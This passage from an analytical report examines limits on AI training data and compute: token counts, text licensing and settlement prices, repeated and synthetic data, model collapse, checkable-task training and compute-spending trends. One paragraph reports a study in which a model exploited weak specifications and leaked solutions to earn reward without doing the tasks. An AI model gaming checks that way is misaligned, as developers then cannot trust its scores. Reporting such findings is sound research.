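| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 |

If the largest training set had kept growing 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's, it would have reached about 200 trillion tokens by August 2026. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which compares the published specifications of recent models, gives no token count for it. The 150 trillion figure is probably an inference, because it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute divided by six times the number of parameters it uses per token.

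These counts are not exactly comparable, because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes its developers tested. Some totals, such as Trinity Large's, also include text that AI models generated. The larger problem is that the table covers only developers who publish such figures, and most of them release their models openly. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP. Under the scaling law, a run of that size would use about 40 trillion tokens, but developers that overtrain may be using several times more.

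DeepSeek seems to be training on much more text than the scaling law recommends. Its V4-Pro model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so training on 33 trillion tokens took about 1e25 FLOP. For that much compute, the scaling law would recommend under 6 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because the law describes models that use all their parameters at once, but it suggests that demand for text can far exceed what the law would predict from compute.

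Even so, 33 trillion tokens is only 22 to 55 percent of the distinct, usable text implied by the 2024 estimate. The predicted window is now in its first year, and no published training set has come close to including all of that text.

### The price of existing text

Villalobos and colleagues counted public text, which developers had mostly been collecting for free. In the 2022 version of their paper, they also described how much more might be available with greater effort. A single rich company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Humanity might collect 10,000 trillion by recording every text message, phone call and video meeting for years, though this was far beyond what people would accept. These quantities resemble points on a supply curve, but the researchers did not estimate what each would cost to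 obtain.

Some prices have since become public. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) records that publishers including The Atlantic, Wiley and Vox Media have licensed text to AI developers. DeepSeek names public data and licensed data as its two sources for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Villalobos and colleagues put all the text on Reddit at very roughly 600 billion tokens, so Google would pay about a hundredth of a cent per word per year. The agreement also covers new posts as they appear, so the price of the old ones is even lower.

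A licence to use text is worth more when the text is harder to get without one. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) studied the sites behind C4, a widely used training set. It found that within about a year, owners had fully restricted some 5 percent of C4's text, and more than a quarter of the text from its most important sources. Kandpal and Raffel note that crawlers routinely ignore these requests. Restrictions therefore put a price on some text that was free, but how much text depends on whether courts and site owners can enforce them.

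The best-documented payment came from a lawsuit. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, and a federal judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the payment is about $3,000 per book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) counts claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works. Claimants share what remains of the fund after lawyers' fees.

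If a book has 100,000 words, $3,000 is 3 cents a word, more than 200 times the Reddit price. But the settlement is poor evidence of what a licence costs. In June 2025 the judge then hearing the case, William Alsup, ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use and that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If other courts agree, a developer can train on a used copy bought for a few dollars, or about a hundredth of a cent per word. If they don't, authors can ask for much more. The price of existing text depends mostly on law and bargaining, because the writers have already done the work.

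### The price of new text

Getting new text written costs money. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They were arguing that developers owe writers compensation, so they chose assumptions that kept the estimate low. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with no time to think or revise, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that speed and wage, each word costs about a fifth of a cent.

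Even at this rate, the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, partly because DeepSeek-V3 cost only $5.576 million to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten companies that train large models. It exceeded 10 percent of revenue at eight of them and total revenue at three.

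These figures are the cost of replacing the text, not what writers would charge to license work they have already published. A blogger gives up little by licensing an article posted years ago. For new text, though, the estimate is much too low. At the assumed rate, the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or 80 cents a word.

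A developer who wanted one trillion new tokens, or about 750 billion words, would pay $37.5 billion at an assumed rate of 5 cents a word. The table compares this with the other prices.

| Basis for the price | Cents per word | Cost of one trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reported licence for Reddit | 0.013 a year | $100 million a year |
| Typing at the median minimum wage | 0.21 | $1.6 billion |
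| Anthropic settlement | 3 | $23 billion |
| Assumed commission | 5 | $37.5 billion |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 80 | $600 billion |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a training run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, which implies roughly $500 million for a run the size of Grok 4's, one of the largest so far. The commissioned text would therefore cost about 75 times as much as such a run, and it would make DeepSeek's training set only 3 percent larger. Typing it would take about 200,000 people working full-time for a year.

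The comparison looks little better for the much larger runs that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, or 520 trillion more than the estimated stock. If developers could repeat new text two to five times, they would need to commission 100 to 260 trillion tokens of ordinary prose. The chips would cost about $200 billion, while the text, at 5 cents a word, would cost $4 trillion to $10 trillion, which is more than any plausible budget could cover.

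Developers pay people to write small amounts of text that the web lacks, such as worked solutions by scientists, programmers or doctors. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion the year before. If all of that had gone on text at 5 cents a word, it would have bought about 27 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's training set. Experts charge far more than that, so the real quantity must be smaller. Presumably developers pay these prices because they expect a page of expert work to improve a model much more than an average web page does, a difference that token counts don't measure.

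AI developers have also begun to buy training environments. An environment is software, such as an imitation of an online shop or an office program, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Paying a writer yields a fixed number of words, but a model can attempt the tasks in one environment thousands of times, so the amount of training material grows with the computing power the developer uses. The attempts are useful only if the software can score them reliably, and the model learns less from them once it has mastered the tasks.

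### Peak data

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start the company Safe Superintelligence, said that AI had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet, while better chips and larger clusters keep increasing computing power. He concluded that pre-training in its familiar form would have to end.

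The evidence supports his premise about public text. The indexed web is growing slowly if at all, while demand has been at least doubling each year. Published training sets have not grown since April 2025, as one would expect from his argument, but they are well below the estimated stock. Their developers may have lacked the computing power to use more text, or preferred to filter it more strictly. DeepSeek, for instance, removes automatically generated pages from its web data.

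Sutskever mentioned AI-generated data and using more computing power to answer each question as possible ways to keep improving AI. Developers can also train larger models on the same text, with diminishing returns.

One reply to the peak data argument is that most text is private. Villalobos and colleagues used four social media platforms to estimate how much text is behind logins. They divided each platform's text by its share of web traffic, which gave totals from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. The average was 760 trillion, roughly comparable to the indexed web. They thought using all of it would delay a shortage by only a couple of years. Developers would also face legal obstacles, and the companies that hold the text are often their competitors. Transcribing video would add even less. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 0.13 to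 1.3 trillion words of speech were uploaded to YouTube each year.

Paid and newly made data could extend the supply for longer, but the low price of web text is a poor guide to what they would cost. Once developers have licensed the existing text they can get, each newly written word costs hundreds of times as much, so the limit on ordinary human prose is close to fixed in practice. Spending may do more to raise the limit on useful training data, if expert work and environments can replace much larger amounts of web text. In 2024 the leading companies were spending far more on compute than on data. Villalobos and colleagues predicted that a data shortage would lead them to spend more on data than on compute, and that their efforts to get more data would succeed. They did not estimate how much useful data a given increase in spending would buy.

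## Experiments on stretching scarce data with more computing

A developer that cannot buy more text at a reasonable price can still buy more computing power. If extra computing can make up for missing text, developers can raise the limit on data by spending more on chips. Researchers have tried training models many times on the same text, having them rewrite text or produce new text, and training them on tasks that software can score.

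### Repeating the same text

Before 2023 most developers trained large language models for a single pass, or epoch, through the whole dataset. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. They compared the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens.

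To generalize from such results, they assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If a dataset has U distinct tokens and the model repeats it R times after the first pass, the training is worth

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

tokens of fresh text. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the best fit was 15.39. For four passes R is 3, so D′ is U × (1 + 15.39 × 0.177), or 3.7 passes of fresh text.

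| Passes over the same text | Equivalent passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

For a model of a given size, compute rises in proportion to the number of passes over the data. A developer that makes 40 passes therefore uses 40 times as much compute as it would for one pass, and gets the equivalent of 15 times as much text.

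The formula predicts too low a loss after many passes over the same data, because it allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. A model that sees the same text often enough starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues observed overfitting but removed such outliers before fitting the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. In its simplest form, their penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters, so repetition does more harm to larger models. They then trained the models that each law predicted would perform best. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2e19 FLOP, this meant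 950 million parameters and seven passes under the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under theirs. Their model had a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 17.7, lower than the 19.3 under the 2023 law.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after roughly four to ten passes, depending on how many tokens the model saw per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, that would take about 25 passes. When every model had the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

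The researchers probably disagree partly because they trained their models differently. Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which makes memorizing harder by continually shrinking a model's parameters during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

### Unlimited computing on a fixed dataset

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become on a fixed dataset with unlimited computing. They began with 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, adding passes over the data or parameters eventually made the models worse. When they raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual level, larger models were consistently better. They also trained several models separately on the same text and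 averaged their predictions. The combined models outperformed a single model of the same total size, perhaps because each one learns different features of the text.

The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text, which is the safer figure. An ensemble takes more computing to run, but a single model can learn from its output. One model with 300 million parameters, trained on the output of eight others of its size, kept 83 percent of the improvement.

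They also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens. This comparison favors the ensemble, because the single model used earlier researchers' settings. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score of one model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

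Training these ensembles takes a great deal of computing. The researchers' tuning rule implies 16 passes over the data for each of the five models, or about 1.3e20 FLOP in total, which is about 10,000 times the 1.2e16 FLOP that the usual scaling law gives for 200 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise found that getting the lowest loss from 100 million tokens took around 7,000 times the usual compute. At a ratio of 10,000, a dataset of 100 trillion tokens would require 3e31 FLOP, 150 times the largest run that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, so developers could achieve only the first part of the gain.

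Other researchers have since improved the method. *q0* (2026) replaces the separately trained models with snapshots from a single run, which takes less computing. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports a loss more than 0.15 lower than that of an earlier recipe. For comparison, Kim and colleagues' changes together lowered their estimate of the best possible loss by 0.58.

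*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) revisited the experiment with models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 3 billion tokens. Smaller batches and a few other changes, such as rearranging the documents before each pass, raised the number of useful passes over 1 billion tokens from 8 to 32 for the largest model.

Small batches lengthen training because they require many more consecutive updates. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Getting nearly the best possible loss would take 214 passes over the text, which would occupy 6,144 H100s for 22.6 years. The run would use about 9e26 FLOP, less than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so a large developer could easily pay for it. Splitting the model across eight times as many chips would shorten the run to about six years, but splitting it further would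 not help. Min describes the extrapolation as illustrative because it goes far beyond the measured sizes. A developer could also use larger batches and accept a higher loss. Even so, the calculation suggests that training time may limit the gains from using more computing on scarce text before the budget does.

### At the scale of the largest training runs

The experiments on unlimited computing that trained models from scratch used at most 3 billion distinct tokens, about a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. Kim and colleagues tested whether their gains shrink with scale by repeating their work, first done with 200 million tokens, with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion. The gains held up over this eightfold range, and the fitted curves imply that they would persist at larger sizes. But each curve has three constants fitted to only four points, and for ensembles the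 points are themselves extrapolations, so the curves are weak evidence about datasets thousands of times larger.

The evidence on repetition comes from larger models but is limited. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the 2023 runs as the only public set that covers repeated text. Of the 232 combinations of model size, dataset and training length in that set, 214 were run only once. Most of the experiments also compare models by loss, which is only a rough guide to what they can do.

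Under the usual scaling law, a 2030 training run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. If the developer had 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, which is near the middle of the 2024 estimate, it would make about eight passes over that text. By the 2023 formula, it would lose only about a fifth of the value of having fresh text throughout.

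Chai and Xiong's results are less encouraging. They tested almost the same ratio, 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, in models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On web text, loss was lowest after about four passes at every size, so half of the eight passes would be wasted or harmful. But Min found 32 passes useful for a model that had less than one distinct token per parameter. If that carries over to models tens of thousands of times larger, a developer in 2030 would run short of compute before it ran out of useful passes. The studies differ mainly in their training methods, which researchers can improve at little cost, so the pessimistic result may not last.

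Developers can also repeat some text more than the rest. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that developers can usefully repeat scarce text much more when they mix it with plentiful general text, and that larger models learn more from the scarce text. This would help most with specialized text, such as mathematics or a language with few speakers.

### Rephrased and synthetic text

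Computing power can also produce text. In the most common method, rephrasing, a model rewrites existing web pages, for instance as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers. If models learn enough from the generated text, its price hardly matters. Generating a trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would cost around $100,000, assuming two operations per parameter for each token and H100s that reach a tenth of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour. Paying people 5 cents a word for the same amount of text would cost $37.5 billion.

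*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of synthetic and web text, using models with 1 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. Rephrased text alone was not significantly better than web text alone. Mixing the two worked substantially better than rephrased text alone, and it made little difference whether the rephrased share was a third or two thirds. The share mattered more for textbook-style synthetic text. A mixture with one third of it overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds was worse than web text alone.

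The benefit seems to persist in somewhat larger models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mainly trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, and checked its findings in models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Adding rephrased text raised benchmark scores by about 5 points, far more than the variation between runs with the same setup. The models still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language.

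*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that for models with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, the company's rephrased text led to scores 7.1 points higher than an older web dataset did and 2.6 points higher than another synthetic dataset did. DatologyAI sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result. Developers also use the method at full scale. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text. This shows that a developer can make synthetic text in such quantities, but not how much original text it replaced.

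*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, with a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on synthetic text. It beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents by 11 to 17 points, even after those models were further trained to follow instructions. This seems to conflict with the finding that synthetic text alone is no better than web text, but the synthetic datasets were very different. The one in *It's All Training* includes instructions, answers and worked reasoning, which ordinary web pages mostly lack.

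It is unclear how much of these gains a frontier developer would see. The model that generates the training text has itself learned from human text, often far more than the experiment gives the new model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge in that larger dataset, and a developer whose models have already trained on all the usable text would not get that benefit.

Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *BeyondWeb* found that better rephrasing models did not reliably produce better training text. Kim and colleagues trained one model only on real text, then trained another of the same size and design on that text mixed with the first model's output. The second model performed better. In that case the extra computing must have extracted more from the original text, as repetition does, and the gain is presumably limited too.

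### Training on a model's own output

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, a decline in quality that occurs when each model trains on text generated by the one before. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), the output can become increasingly uniform and meaningless.

The result depends on what happens to the original data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) distinguishes replacing old data with generated data from adding generated data to it. The simplest example is a model that only estimates an average. The first generation makes its estimate from T real measurements with variance σ². Each later generation draws T artificial values centered on the latest estimate and estimates the average again. If it uses only the new values, every generation adds a sampling error of the same size, and after n generations the variance of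 the estimate is nσ²/T. If it keeps all the earlier values, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its error counts for less and less. The variance is then

(σ²/T) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

and this never exceeds 1.65σ²/T. After ten generations, replacing the data has multiplied the variance by 10, and adding to it by 1.55.

Researchers have proved similar results for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace the old, but stays bounded when the data accumulate. Their result concerned the average outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthened it by proving that accumulation prevents collapse with probability one.

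Developers can avoid the worst form of collapse by keeping their old datasets. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports that some researchers argue that accumulating data only delays it. The proofs also concern one simple model learning from its own output, while the web contains the output of many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers a group of models that learn only from one another, and finds that another model that takes some of its data from this group may degrade even if most of its data is natural.

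Avoiding collapse also does not guarantee improvement. In the example of the average, the estimate after ten generations of artificial values is worse than the first one, because those values add no new information about the real quantity. To improve, a developer needs some way to tell good output from bad.

### Tasks that software can check

For some tasks, software can check a model's answers, as it does in the training environments that AI developers buy. Researchers call training a model this way reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The method suits mathematics problems with known solutions and computer programs that have to pass tests. *RLVE* (2025) uses programs that both write the problems and check the answers. One of these programs generates lists of numbers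 for the model to sort, and a difficulty setting makes the lists longer. A developer can generate as many of these problems as it has the computing power to use.

Many of them would teach the model nothing, however. Common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same problem, so they need some attempts to succeed and others to fail. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

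1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, the chance of a useful result is 99 percent when the model succeeds half the time, 8 percent when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 0.8 percent when it succeeds once in a thousand. On hard problems, halving the success rate therefore roughly doubles the computing needed for a useful result. More spending helps as long as the model occasionally succeeds. If it never does, the developer has to find easier problems or score the attempts more finely.

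*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) breaks hard problems into parts and uses them to build new problems of suitable difficulty. Starting from problems that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts, the method produced usable new problems for 74.7 percent of them, compared with 43.8 percent when a model generated new problems directly. Training on the method's problems led to a score of 69.2, compared with 65.3 for the original problems and 63.9 for the directly generated ones. *T1* (2026), which trains models to use a computer's command line, gives partial credit for each requirement that an attempt meets.

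Tasks of this kind are harder to build than sorting problems. *UI-Mate* (2026), on models that operate graphical programs, says that writing tasks by hand is expensive because the instructions, starting conditions and scoring must all agree. Language models can write the tasks, but they make many mistakes. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6 percent of generated web tasks could be carried out. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7 percent.

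A model may also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a tool that can prove whether a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification fully describes the task. The model earned 53.9 percent of the available reward on new tasks, but the researchers found that weak specifications and leaked parts of solutions had made some of that reward easy to earn. After they filtered out such tasks and trained on a harder set, the model reached only 9.7 percent.

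For much valuable work, nobody can write an adequate specification. A program can check whether a proof is valid or a list is sorted, but not whether an essay is persuasive or a business plan is sound. Practice on checkable tasks may also improve a model's performance on this other work, though it is hard to say by how much. Where it doesn't, developers have to pay people to judge the results or wait to see how they turn out, and more computing power does little to speed up either.

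## Extrapolated trends and the spending they assume

The simplest way to forecast computing power is to measure how fast it has grown and extend the line. If the largest training run today takes C₀ operations, and such runs grow by a factor g each year, then after T years the largest run will take

C = C₀ × g^T

A forecaster who uses this formula doesn't need to estimate factories, power stations or budgets, and the method has worked well in AI so far. But computing power grew largely because companies spent more on it each year, so anyone who extends the trend also assumes that spending will keep rising.

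### Measuring the growth rate

The usual estimate for g is 4 to 5. Epoch AI derived it from models released up to May 2024, and the result depends on which models a forecaster includes and where the trend begins.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at the time | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
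| Ten largest at the time | After 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Language models grew fastest because they started small and had to catch up with other kinds of AI, which they did around 2020. The figure of 4.2 excludes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3. Over four years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 256, and fivefold annual growth multiplies it by 625.

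Epoch AI checked its estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year against past models. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. Growth at that rate gives 4e25 to 8e25 FLOP by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, which took an estimated 5e25. This was an easy test, because Gemini Ultra was one of the models Epoch AI used to estimate the growth rate. A forecaster in 2020 would have measured growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the largest ones, which gives a range of 2e25 to 3e26 FLOP.

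Later data allow a fairer test of the trend. If training compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year from Gemini Ultra, the largest run would have used 4.5e26 to 6.5e26 FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, took 5e26. The trend can't yet be checked this way for 2026. It implies a run of at least 2e27 FLOP by July 2026, but Grok 4's is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of, and few developers of closed models have published enough since early 2025 for outsiders to estimate their compute.

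The intervals in the table describe how well a line fits past data. They don't include the chance that companies will stop raising their budgets.

### What the growth consists of

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, developers of the largest models used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the measured 4.2, because many models lack data on one or more of them.

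Growth in training compute can also be split between higher spending and cheaper computing. Spending on large training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown 1.35-fold a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47, according to an estimate used in Epoch AI's study of how long training runs should last. On the same logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three fifths of the growth and cheaper computing for about a fifth. The remainder probably reflects better utilization and differences between the samples. "Spending" here means the cost of the chips for the duration of the run, so a longer run counts as more spending even if the developer buys no new chips.

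Some of this growth could continue even if world spending on AI chips stopped rising. Better chips would still increase the capacity sold by about 35 percent a year. The total in use would at first grow faster than that, because each year's purchases are large compared with everything bought before. If annual additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year until spending leveled off, the total would then grow by about 80 percent in the first year, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

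Longer runs don't require more chips either, but developers have a reason not to extend them forever. A run that must finish by a given date can do more work if it starts earlier, but an early start commits the developer to older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L is worth

L × e^(−rL)

and this is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year. With chips improving 1.35-fold, r is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth of 4.2-fold a year falls to about 2.7-fold.

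A developer can also devote more of its existing chips to a single training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most research computing goes to other work, such as experiments. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and used roughly half of its computing that year for research and training. At 16-bit precision, half of those chips running for six months at 40 percent utilization could complete about 5e27 FLOP, about 10 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But OpenAI could make this shift only once, and would have to stop nearly all its experiments to do it. A tenfold increase would sustain fivefold annual growth for about 17 months. Epoch AI's 2025 newsletter *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly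 estimated that developers could sustain fivefold growth this way for another one to two years.

### A larger share of the world's chips

Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 it reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The second figure is lower partly because it leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. It also measures new sales rather than the accumulated total.

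It is therefore hard to say whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI has found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia was between generations of chips. Forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate they assume. Over four years, capacity grows 119-fold at the older rate and 39-fold at the newer one.

The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. The computing capacity of the largest single data center has also grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months, which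 is a 3.3-fold increase each year.

Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, according to the median estimates that Epoch AI published in September. Between 12 and 16 million were in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install, so the five developers had 38 to 51 percent of the total. Smaller developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks used most of the rest.

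Suppose that two developers start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share after T years is

20% × (4/3)^T

so it doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or 2.4 years. It reaches 80 percent after 4.8 years and 100 percent after 5.6. If the total grows only 2.5-fold, in line with the latest sales, the share doubles in 1.5 years and reaches 100 percent after 3.4 years, which would be in mid-2029. The two developers would have to slow down before then, since other users won't give up every chip.

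This extrapolation was presented as a naive illustration, and its growth rates are uncertain. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their demand also encourages suppliers to produce more, so the total supply of computing power depends partly on what they do.

For now, a developer short of computing power can buy it from someone who values it less. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. The deal added no chips to the world's supply, so estimating supply elasticity from one developer's purchases would give a figure much too high for the industry.

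Once the leading developers have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as total chip production. Josh You calculated that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure on AI to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, spending would have to nearly triple each year, reaching about $9 trillion in 2029. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

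Even the slower trend in chip sales requires spending to grow 1.85-fold a year, because the capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year while a dollar buys 1.35 times as much capacity each year. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1 percent of world output. Four more years of 1.85-fold growth would bring it to about $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of current world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year, close to the required 85 percent, but that spending already takes up most of their operating profits.

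### Borrowing against future revenue

Companies can borrow when their profits are too small to cover their spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance Anthropic's new computing capacity. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic had announced its plan to invest $50 billion.

Other companies borrow to buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Lenders led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines. They release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the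 machines that secure it.

Five more companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centers and supply their capacity to Anthropic.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Supplier's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, senior (A1) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom |
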